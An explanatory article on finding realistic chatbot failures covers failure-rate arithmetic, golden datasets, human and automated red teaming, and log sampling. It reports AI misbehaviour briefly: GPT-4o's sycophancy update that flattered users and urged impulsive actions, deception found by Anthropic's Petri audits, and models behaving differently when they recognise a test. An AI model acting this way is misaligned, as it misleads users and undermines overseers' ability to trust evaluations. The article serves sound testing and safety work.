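# How realistic failures are found in deployed chatbots

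## What a realistic failure is and why the choice of test inputs matters

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a large language model, which is a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text that composes each reply piece by piece and partly at random. Developers test a chatbot before releasing it, usually on questions they wrote or collected. Users then ask their own questions, which may be unfinished or misspelt, concern a regional tax form that no tester thought of, or come at the end of a long conversation about something else. A chatbot can do well on every prepared question and still give some of these users bad answers.

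Developers and outside researchers look for realistic failures in several ways. They rerun a fixed set of inputs, called a golden dataset, on each new version, or have people or other models search for inputs that make the system fail (red teaming). They also read samples of real conversations, search the logs for signs of trouble, create awkward everyday inputs, and feed past conversations to an unreleased model. All of these methods involve choosing inputs and examining the replies, and the choice of inputs largely determines what can be learned from the replies.

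### Failures, judges and traffic

In an invented example, someone with raw chicken in the fridge asks a chatbot "how long is chicken ok for". The chatbot answers fluently and confidently that chicken keeps for three to four days. That is the usual advice for cooked chicken, but for raw chicken it is one or two days. The answer is wrong for this person, who says thanks and closes the window.

A *failure* is a response that breaks a stated standard because it is wrong, harmful, dishonest or useless for the user's goal. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether a response fails. For the chicken answer, the standard might be that food advice must be safe on every ordinary reading of the question, and the judge might be a food-safety specialist. The same answer would pass under a laxer standard that only required the advice to be true of some chicken.

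A *realistic failure* is one that occurs on inputs real users send in ordinary use. The chicken question is an example. A chatbot that gives out weapon instructions after someone pastes in a carefully engineered page of text has also failed, perhaps far more seriously, but few people write to a chatbot that way. *Production traffic* means the conversations users have with a released chatbot, including hostile ones. The *failure rate* is the share of that traffic that contains a given failure.

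Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows an older software engineering term, "oracle", for the judge. Zhao says a failure must be kept separate from the judgement about it, since a judge can miss real failures and flag acceptable replies. The risk is greatest when errors are plausible. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues on several model families, in which models adapted to follow instructions were right more often but also declined fewer questions and gave more believable wrong answers. People checking the answers missed some of the errors, particularly on hard questions.

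Users do not reliably point out failures either. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. Two of their categories closely fit the chicken case: the "confidence trap", a wrong answer that the user accepts because it sounds certain, and the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user had in mind. The models in WildChat are now old, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message conversations. Failures were much less common, but most still met the original definition of a failure with no overt sign from the user.

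Potts and Sudhof's judge found some kind of failure in 63% of the 100,000 conversations. That rate is far higher than the one-in-a-million chances that safety researchers worry about, probably in large part because they count any reply that misses the user's goal, while a safety researcher may count only dangerous ones. The definition of failure also matters, on a smaller scale, in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which collected 9,000 replies to 90 prompts from each of several models. At the most predictable setting, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of replies. Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%, a substantially higher share than GPT-OSS. The gap between the two models' failure rates therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

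A failure rate also needs a unit, which can be the turn (one message and its reply), the conversation or the user. Zhao's example of a properly stated claim is that, with 95% confidence, a customer-support chatbot fails in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes, with each dispute counted as one unit. The claim also specifies which customers it covers and how severe a failure must be to count. Zhao made up the threshold, but a bare "2.5% failure rate" would omit the customers, the unit, the severity and the confidence level.

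### The failure rate as a weighted sum

For an ordinary program with fixed behaviour, each input either triggers a failure or does not. If 2% of the inputs users send trigger a failure, the failure probability is 2%. To calculate this probability in general, Zhao assigns each possible input 1 if it fails and 0 if it works, multiplies that value by how often the input occurs, and adds up the results.

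A chatbot complicates this, because the same message can draw a good reply on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday. The 0 or 1 becomes an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one fixed input produces the failure when the model's response is sampled at random. There are also far too many possible messages to list, so the practical version groups them into kinds:

failure rate = p₁ × f₁ + p₂ × f₂ + … + pₙ × fₙ

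Each p is the share of traffic from one kind of input, and the shares add up to 1. Each f is the chance of failure on that kind, which is the average elicitation probability of its inputs, weighted by how often users send each one.

An invented example with three kinds of input shows how lopsided the sum can be. The unit is one message and its reply.

| Kind of input | Share of traffic | Chance of failure | Failures per 100,000 messages | Share of all failures | Failures expected in a test of 500 |
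|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 6% | 0.005 |
| Unusual everyday questions | 4.9% | 1 in 500 | 9.8 | 62% | 1 |
| Hostile inputs | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 5 | 32% | 25 |
| All traffic | 100% | about 1 in 6,350 | about 15.8 | 100% | 0.08 |

A tester who tries 500 common questions has a 99.5% chance of seeing no failures. If another tester tries 500 hostile inputs, they will see about 25 failures and arrive at a failure rate of 5%, which is more than 300 times the true rate across all traffic. Each has measured the failure rate f for one kind of input, but neither has tested the kind that produces most of the failures. Even a random sample of 500 messages from all traffic would probably contain no failures.

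The unusual everyday questions stand for the *long tail*, the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of traffic. In the example, halving the chance of failure on these questions would prevent about as many failures as stopping every failure caused by hostile input. This comparison counts failures without weighing their harm. One successful request for weapon instructions may matter more than thousands of clumsy answers about chicken, so it makes sense to keep a separate rate for each kind of failure.

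The average also hides how unevenly failures are spread across users. Suppose one user sends 1,000 common questions in a year and another sends 1,000 unusual ones. If the failure occurs independently on each message, the first user has about a 1% chance of seeing it during the year and the second about 86%. Zhao calls reliability user-specific in this sense.

Experiments with real models show the same dependence on the mix. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If four tasks in five resemble the first test, a weighted average gives about 84% correct; with the proportions reversed, it gives about 62%. The result for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was much steadier under the same changes, as the formula predicts for a model that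 does about equally well on every kind of task, since the weights then hardly matter. The mixes in the experiment were illustrations, not measurements from real users.

### Where the shares come from

Software engineers call the full set of shares an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate one, which is to divide the possible inputs into non-overlapping groups and count the usage log entries in each. The inputs within a group should be about equally difficult, so the groups need to be based on whatever predicts difficulty, such as the type of task or the amount of evidence available for an answer.

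Published figures on chatbot traffic fall well short of that. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. The sample covers accounts that individuals manage and excludes enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. But "practical advice" includes both the vague chicken question and a clear one about boiling an egg, and a topic's share of requests doesn't show which of them the chatbot gets wrong.

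Wording alone can make that much difference. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small and now old model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A tester who tries only one tidy version of each question may therefore get a misleading f for the whole group. By itself, this extreme gap is weak evidence about everyday failures, because users may rarely write in the formats that give the lowest accuracy.

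These shares also change over time. The 34% in Rijo's title dates from July 2024, so writing's share fell by more than a third in about two years. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put multimedia requests at 7.8% of messages after a new image tool came out in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, individual users had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as at the start. If the unusual questions in the invented example doubled to 9.8% of traffic and common ones fell by the same amount, the failure rate would rise from about 15.8 to 25.5 per 100,000 even if the model stayed the same.

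### Discovery and measurement

People test chatbots for two purposes that are easily confused. One is discovery, which means learning that a kind of failure exists so that someone can study and perhaps fix it. The other is measurement, which means estimating how often users encounter it. Zhao calls the first debug testing and the second acceptance testing.

A tester who wants to find failures should choose inputs that are likely to cause them. In the invented example, 500 hostile inputs yield 25 failures, while 500 random messages most likely yield none. But failures collected this way don't show how common any of them is. Zhao illustrates this with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that appeared on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing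 a single fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. A product with a long list of discovered failures may therefore rarely fail in use.

Similar caution applies to benchmarks, the public test sets developers use to compare models. Benchmark designers often choose hard tasks because easy ones would not separate good models from better ones. So a score of 90% does not mean that users get a bad answer one time in ten. Zhao allows that a benchmark can support a claim about real use if someone shows how its tasks relate to what users send.

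One test can sometimes serve both purposes, if the tester corrects for the biased choice of inputs afterwards. Suppose someone tries 500 inputs of each kind in the example and finds the expected 26 failures in 1,500 replies. The raw proportion is 1.7%, about 110 times too high. Multiplying each kind's failure proportion by its share of traffic and adding the results gives a corrected estimate of about 15.8 per 100,000. This estimate is imprecise at this sample size, because each failure among the unusual questions adds 9.8 per 100,000, and a run of 500 could easily contain none or two. A confidence interval can show how wide the margin of error is. A worse problem is that reweighting can't account for kinds of input the tester never thought of, because they aren't in the table.

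*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety tests vary the inputs but take only one or a few replies to each. In its experiment, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 plainly harmful requests when sampled once per request. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Those requests are hostile, so the percentages don't apply directly to everyday questions, but a small f can go unnoticed in the same way for any kind of input. One good answer about chicken is therefore weak evidence that the next person to ask will also get a good answer.

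### What scale does to small chances

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of queries. Angell and colleagues give the simplest case, in which a one-in-a-million chance of failure per query, at a million queries a day, gives one expected failure a day. They mistakenly equate this expected count with the probability of seeing a failure on a given day. If queries fail independently, about 37% of days will pass without a failure and others will have two or three.

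ChatGPT's traffic is thousands of times larger than that. OpenAI counted more than 3 billion user messages a day in the summer of 2025, when the service had around 700 million users, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item relaying CNBC. The daily total is probably higher now, since ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. At 3 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 3,000 times a day. With the same traffic, the invented chatbot from the table would fail about 470,000 times a day, and about 294,000 of those failures would be on unusual everyday questions.

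The multiplication gives an accurate count only if the failure rate is accurate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* also multiplies a failure probability by a query volume to get expected incidents, and offers the result as a first approximation. But its probability gives each of the 90 test prompts equal weight, so the result holds for a service whose users send prompts that fail as often as those 90. A real chatbot's failure rate has to come from the inputs its users send, and a sample of those will rarely include the rarest failures. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen replies has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million replies.

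## Golden datasets and red teaming

A random sample of replies seldom contains a rare failure, so developers choose many of their test inputs deliberately. They collect inputs they already know are important in a golden dataset, and they use red teaming to search for failures that nobody has thought of yet.

### Building a golden dataset

Suppose a small company runs a cooking chatbot, and its food-safety specialist hears about the wrong answer on raw chicken. To keep later versions from repeating it, she copies the user's message into the golden dataset exactly as typed, "how long is chicken ok for". She also includes any earlier messages in the conversation, because they can change what a good reply would be. If the user had already said that the chicken was roasted, three to four days would be right. She takes other cases from complaints, common questions in the logs and the company's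 own rules, such as a rule that the chatbot must respect any allergy the user has mentioned.

Then she decides what counts as a pass. For a question with one right answer, such as the safe temperature for a fridge, she needs only an approved answer to compare replies with. The chicken question has many good replies, so she writes a grading rule. The reply must ask whether the chicken is raw or cooked, or give the storage time for both, and must never say that raw chicken can be kept for more than two days. The judge applies this rule to each reply.

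When a new version is ready, the company sends every case to both the old and new versions under the same settings, and the same judge grades the replies. Testing only one reply per case can easily miss an occasional failure. If the new version gives the dangerous chicken answer 10% of the time, the company has a 90% chance of missing the problem with one try and about a 12% chance with twenty.

The last step is deciding whether to release the new version. A case that the old version passed and the new one fails is a regression, and the company can refuse to release the new version until someone has fixed it. But applying this rule to every failure would block most releases, even good ones. If a good version fails each of 400 cases 0.5% of the time, at least one case fails in 87% of runs. It makes sense to rerun a failed case before acting on it, and to keep the strictest limits for cases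 where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that an update to ChatGPT went through in early 2025. Offline evaluations, which use stored datasets rather than live users, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Only some checks could block a launch. The safety tests that could do so dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) mainly to track progress.

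### What a fixed set does well and how it decays

Both versions of the chatbot answer the same questions, so a difference in score can't come from one getting a harder batch. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's testing work, also says that shared datasets make models easy to compare.

The comparison works best case by case. If the old and new versions each pass 450 of 500 cases, the new version could still have corrected 20 old failures and introduced 20 new ones. A fixed set also remains useful after the people who built it leave. An engineer who joins the cooking company in three years and has never heard of the chicken problem will still find out if a new version brings it back.

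A golden dataset becomes outdated as people's habits change. By May 2025, OpenAI had noticed people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A dataset from before that change would contain few such conversations, so a chatbot's score on it would still reflect the old mix of traffic.

Approved answers can be wrong too, either from the start or because a food agency has since revised its advice. A model that gives the current advice will then fail the test, and a developer who trusts the score may train the model to stop giving the correct answer. Someone has to review the approved answers as well as the model's replies.

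Repeated use also makes a test less reliable. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training, from gaming, where developers optimise for a score until it stops tracking what they wanted to measure. Scores can also become inflated, to a lesser degree, without any cheating. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of a chatbot, each of which would pass 90% of a very large set of similar cases, and keeps the one that scores best on a golden dataset of 200. If the versions make unrelated errors, the winner will score about 94%, with the extra four points due to luck. A second set of cases that nobody uses for choosing between versions gives a fairer figure.

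Even a current, correct and unseen dataset contains only cases that someone thought to include. Safety benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm", as Bullwinkel and colleagues put it, and new abilities can bring harms that no dataset covers yet. A developer can also lack a test for a failure it already knows about and has written rules against, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o rollback

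On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI says it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

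The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results with those for the old one. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt"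 slightly off. They were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the model based on the positive user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B result was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed, because OpenAI's measures in such tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on a test that measures their approval. OpenAI accepts that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

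Only the expert testers' impressions suggested that something was wrong with the update. It is hard to say how much weight such impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. After users had encountered the failure, OpenAI decided to let qualitative concerns like these block a launch, planned an optional early test with volunteers, and added sycophancy tests to the launch process, in effect adding the cases that the golden dataset had lacked.

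### Red teaming by people

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Computer security specialists later adopted it for people who play the attacker. For chatbots, the term is used more loosely for almost any deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail.

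Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team starts from a harm that could occur in real use and works backwards to how it might happen. How the product will be used matters as much as what it can do, since the same model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction. The testers decide who they are pretending to be, try inputs, vary the promising ones, and record the steps that led to a failure so that others can reproduce it. A separate product team works on the fix. The red team then tests again, because a fix may be incomplete or may cause new problems.

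Microsoft's team plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident, as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when it reaches an ordinary user, yet most safety research assumes hostile intent. In one exercise, the testers posed as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. This procedure comes close to measuring an elicitation probability, using prompts that real users might plausibly send.

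A red team's findings depend heavily on who is in it and how long they have. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from before 2024, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Paid crowdworkers and visitors to a live event had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder ones unexplored. In two of the exercises, red teaming reportedly continued for six or seven months before release. Detailed instructions steer testers towards harms the organiser already has in mind, while vague ones can produce findings with little bearing on real use.

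Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Only half of the exercises came with published examples of that behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The lack of withheld models is only weak evidence that red teaming has no influence on releases, since all six cases had public reports and a company might say little about a model it had dropped. Still, an outsider learns very little from a developer's claim to have red-teamed a model unless the developer also says what the testers looked for and what happened next. Feffer and colleagues call evaluations of this kind "necessary but perhaps insufficient" as tests of safety.

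Opening red teaming to the public is one way to make up for the narrowness of in-house teams. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reviews the complaint that company teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users would name. In one of the three public exercises it describes, testers in nine countries looked for cultural bias in different languages. The results supplied material for new benchmarks, which shows how a failure found by a red team can become a case in a golden dataset.

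### Red teaming by models

Human testers are slow and get tired, and reading disturbing replies all day can harm them. A language model can do much of the work instead. Usually, one model sends messages to the chatbot under test, basing each one on the previous reply, and a second model judges the replies. This loop can run thousands of times without supervision. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 42 added AI to otherwise manual methods, typically to write the test inputs or find the errors, and 20 relied on people alone. The rest used automatic search to alter a prompt until it caused a failure, or targeted a particular component, such as the model's handling of rare languages.

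Microsoft built its own red-teaming tool, PyRIT, and moved from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. One advantage is that testers can send a model the same input many times to measure how often it fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models were good enough at judging simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine and other specialised fields, where the team had to bring in experts.

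Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, applies the same idea to longer conversations. A researcher chooses a scenario, called a seed, and an automated auditor talks to the target model over many turns, with simulated users and tools. Petri then scores and summarises what the target did. Researchers can test an idea about a model's behaviour with a few minutes of hands-on work. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the first trial covered 14 models and found deception, among other problems.

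Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the conversations more realistic, because a model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) may behave differently in it. Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, separated the auditor from the target so that researchers can adjust each independently. At the same time, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

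Automation lets a team test many more conversations, but someone still has to choose the scenarios. If none of them involves a hurried person with raw chicken, a million conversations won't reveal the problem. Petri's scores can show that one model deceives more than another on the same seeds, but because its users are simulated, the scores alone can't show how often real users encounter deception.

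### Why an attack success rate is not a failure rate

Red teams often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of targets that produced a failure. It makes a very large difference which of the two it is. Suppose each attempt on one target succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

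If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows how the same chatbot can look safe or unsafe depending on how many attempts the tester makes.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
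| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A chatbot with a reported attack success rate of 63% per target may have resisted 99% of the attempts, because one successful attempt is enough for a target to count. The rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed per target, and two models' rates are comparable only if both models faced the same number.

The formula also assumes that p is the same for every target. If a model always complies with one of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 99, the average chance per attempt is again 1%, but 100 attempts at each request still succeed on only one. Real models fall between this case and a uniform p. The small model that Angell and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests on a single try, yet about a quarter of the requests drew none in 10,000 tries. If every request had a 1.6% chance, a few hundred tries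 each would have drawn harmful answers to nearly all of them, so the chances must have varied widely between requests. For human testers, the formula underestimates success, because their chance tends to rise as they learn from failed attempts.

A red team doesn't have the information needed to turn its results into a failure rate. Suppose that one user in 10,000 tries an attack and makes up to 20 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. That user has about an 18% chance of succeeding, so the failure reaches roughly 2 users in 100,000. A red team that made 100 attempts per target would report a 63% success rate for the same chatbot. Both numbers are correct, but only the first is a failure rate, and it depends on invented figures for how many users try the attack and how many attempts they make. Even the chance of success per attempt can be unknown. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out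 that a team that has found one input that produced a harmful reply may not know how likely that input, or a similar one, is to do so again.

### The case for searching anyway

Developers who study ordinary traffic still need to test with attacks to find severe harms. A reply that occurs once in a million responses will rarely appear in a sample small enough to read, even if a large service produces it thousands of times a day, and before release there is no traffic to sample. Testers who know what they are looking for can try the inputs most likely to cause the reply.

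When someone is trying to cause harm, the success rate over many attempts is also close to what matters. A person seeking weapon instructions can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so lowering p from 1% to 0.01% raises the average from 100 to 10,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues doubt that developers can ever make success impossible. They describe the aim as making an attack take more resources, ideally more than the attacker could gain from it.

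The argument is weaker for everyday failures. A user who gets bad advice about chicken is not repeatedly trying to get it, and the team is looking for many mediocre replies rather than a single terrible one. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret, because the failure may be rare or the team may have spent its hour on whatever was easiest to break, as the crowdworkers did in Feffer and colleagues' cases.

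### The same applications under three kinds of test

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tried the methods side by side in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The three tasks were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a user's dietary needs, and planning travel.

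Each task had three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent a short fixed list of prompts, much like a tiny golden dataset. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to include an allergen in a recipe. In field testing, people received a loosely worded everyday goal, such as planning a meal to suit their own diet, and chatted with the application until they had what they needed. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled in the red teaming in September and October 2024.

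Seven annotators then labelled 508 conversations, which was difficult even with written rules. In the larger of two sets of labels that NIST (2025) published, annotators were asked 741 times whether the application had broken its rules, and 111 times (15%) they could not tell. NIST counted both giving out forbidden information and withholding permitted information as violations. Red teamers also reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether it was obvious when an attack had worked.

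Greenberg and colleagues give results for three applications, one per task, based on 196 annotated sessions and ratings from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk that the application is unreliable or unfit for its task. At the two levels with human testers, the published scores combine the annotators' labels with the testers' own ratings, and the annotators answered extra questions. The last two columns of the table therefore average only the annotators' answers to the five questions that NIST used at all three levels.

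| Task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Red teaming, shared questions | Field testing, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

In the published scores, red teaming looks worst for travel, field testing for television, and the fixed prompts for meals. On the shared questions, though, red teaming gives a somewhat higher score than field testing for every application, as one would expect when people are trying to cause trouble. The fixed prompts give scores well below both kinds of human testing for two applications and far above them for the third.

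Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. The field testers may have missed faults that annotators saw, the model may perform badly on single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble real use. NIST's published list of prompts makes the last two quite plausible. Seven of the eight meal prompts are requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy or a 50-dollar budget. Four begin with phrases like "Ok, thanks", which make little sense if a program sends each prompt as a new conversation. The application's risk score for whether it worked at all was 9.00 with the fixed prompts and 1.88 in field testing. A developer who had only the fixed prompts might have spent weeks repairing an application that people could use reasonably well.

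Some evidence also suggests that field testers miss faults. The typical field tester of the television application strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, giving it the lowest possible risk score on that question, but annotators scored rule-breaking in the field-testing conversations at 3.26. People who haven't seen a series can't easily recognise a spoiler, although some of the violations may have been the application withholding harmless information.

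All of these differences are based on small numbers of people, and the scores have no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank the models, and attribute some of the meal planner's highest scores to small samples. The pilot is better evidence that the levels can disagree than of how much they usually disagree.

Field testing could reveal more with more testers. NIST expects large numbers of field-testing conversations to show how often an application helps or harms people, and whom. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that the varied prompts of thousands of testers are hard to anticipate, so a model is less likely to have already seen them than to have seen the prompts in a benchmark. Nineteen testers are too few for either purpose. They also worked on tasks that NIST had chosen, so their conversations don't show how many real users would have asked the meal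 planner about something else, such as whether the chicken in the fridge was still safe to eat.

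## Drawing a sample of real conversations

Once a chatbot is public, its logs record what people ask, so the company no longer has to guess. A busy service collects far more conversations than anyone could read, so someone has to pick a sample for the judge. That means deciding what counts as one item and then how to choose the items.

### Turns, conversations or users

Suppose the cooking chatbot has 900 light users, who each have one two-turn conversation a week, and 100 heavy users, who each have 50 six-turn conversations a week. A certain failure occurs in 10% of the light users' conversations and 2% of the heavy users'. The company's estimate of the failure rate will depend on whether it draws users, conversations or turns at random.

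| What the company draws | Heavy users' share of the sample | Share of sampled items whose conversation contains the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Users, then one conversation from each | 10% | 9.2% |
| Conversations | 85% | 3.2% |
| Turns | 94% | 2.5% |

The failure rate per conversation is 3.2%. If we pick a user at random and then one of their conversations, the chance of the failure is 9.2%, which is higher because light users count as much as heavy ones. The 2.5% figure, which is easy to mistake for one of the other two, comes from drawing turns but judging whole conversations, so a six-turn conversation counts three times as much as a two-turn one.

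Anthropic has sampled its logs in two of these ways. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's system for analysing conversations with Claude. For some analyses, Anthropic draws replies at random and keeps the latest sampled reply from each conversation, along with everything before it. If it draws 1% of all replies, a conversation with one reply has a 1% chance of being sampled, and one with 20 replies has an 18% chance. For its general figures on how people use Claude, Anthropic draws conversations directly, so a conversation's length doesn't affect its chance of being sampled.

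OpenAI has also limited the weight of heavy users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations. For a separate group of about 130,000 users, they built one sample in which people appear in proportion to the number of messages they send, and another with at most six messages per person.

Heavy and light users ask for different things. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Most people used it on only a few days, so a plain random sample would have contained very few regular users. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 from those active on 50 days or more. The most active users wrote more complex messages and asked for more programming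 and professional writing. They also completed more of their tasks, but this finding is weaker because a language model judged completion, and two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Many conversations labeled "incomplete" had no task, such as those where the user said only "Hi".

Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2% during the study, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Individual users changed their habits very little. A sample that a company drew in April would therefore have been out of date by September.

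### Choosing which items to read

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which gives every conversation the same chance of being chosen. The sample's proportions estimate those in the log without any correction, and the reviewer doesn't need to know in advance what might be wrong. However, small groups barely appear. If 3% of the cooking chatbot's conversations are in Portuguese, a uniform sample of 400 will contain about 12 of them, too few to show whether the chatbot confuses Portuguese names for cuts of meat.

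A stratified sample fixes this by dividing the log into groups, such as languages or topics, and drawing a set number from each. The company could read 100 Portuguese conversations and 300 others, as long as it weights the Portuguese ones down to their share of the log when it estimates the overall failure rate. But someone has to define the groups first, and standard topic lists can hide what matters locally. Another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It derived its topics from the conversations and found local needs, including religion, translation and earning money online, that a fixed list folds into generic categories.

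Reviewers can also read only conversations with a warning signal, such as a retry, a thumbs-down or an unusually slow reply. They find many more failures per hour this way, but miss any that don't trigger the signal. Potts and Sudhof found that most failures in WildChat drew no overt reaction from the user. This is partly because 63% of the conversations they labelled had only one user message, so the user couldn't complain about the reply or try again. But even in longer conversations, about half of the failures drew no overt reaction.

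Another possible signal is a flag from a classifier, a model that detects suspicious messages automatically. A classifier that works well on one sort of text may do badly on chatbot messages. An early test of this was ToxicChat, a 2023 benchmark by Lin and colleagues made up of messages real users had sent to an open-source chatbot. Toxicity detectors trained on existing datasets, such as social media comments, performed poorly on it. Those detectors are now old and the result may not hold for current ones, but it is a reason to test a detector on real messages before relying on it.

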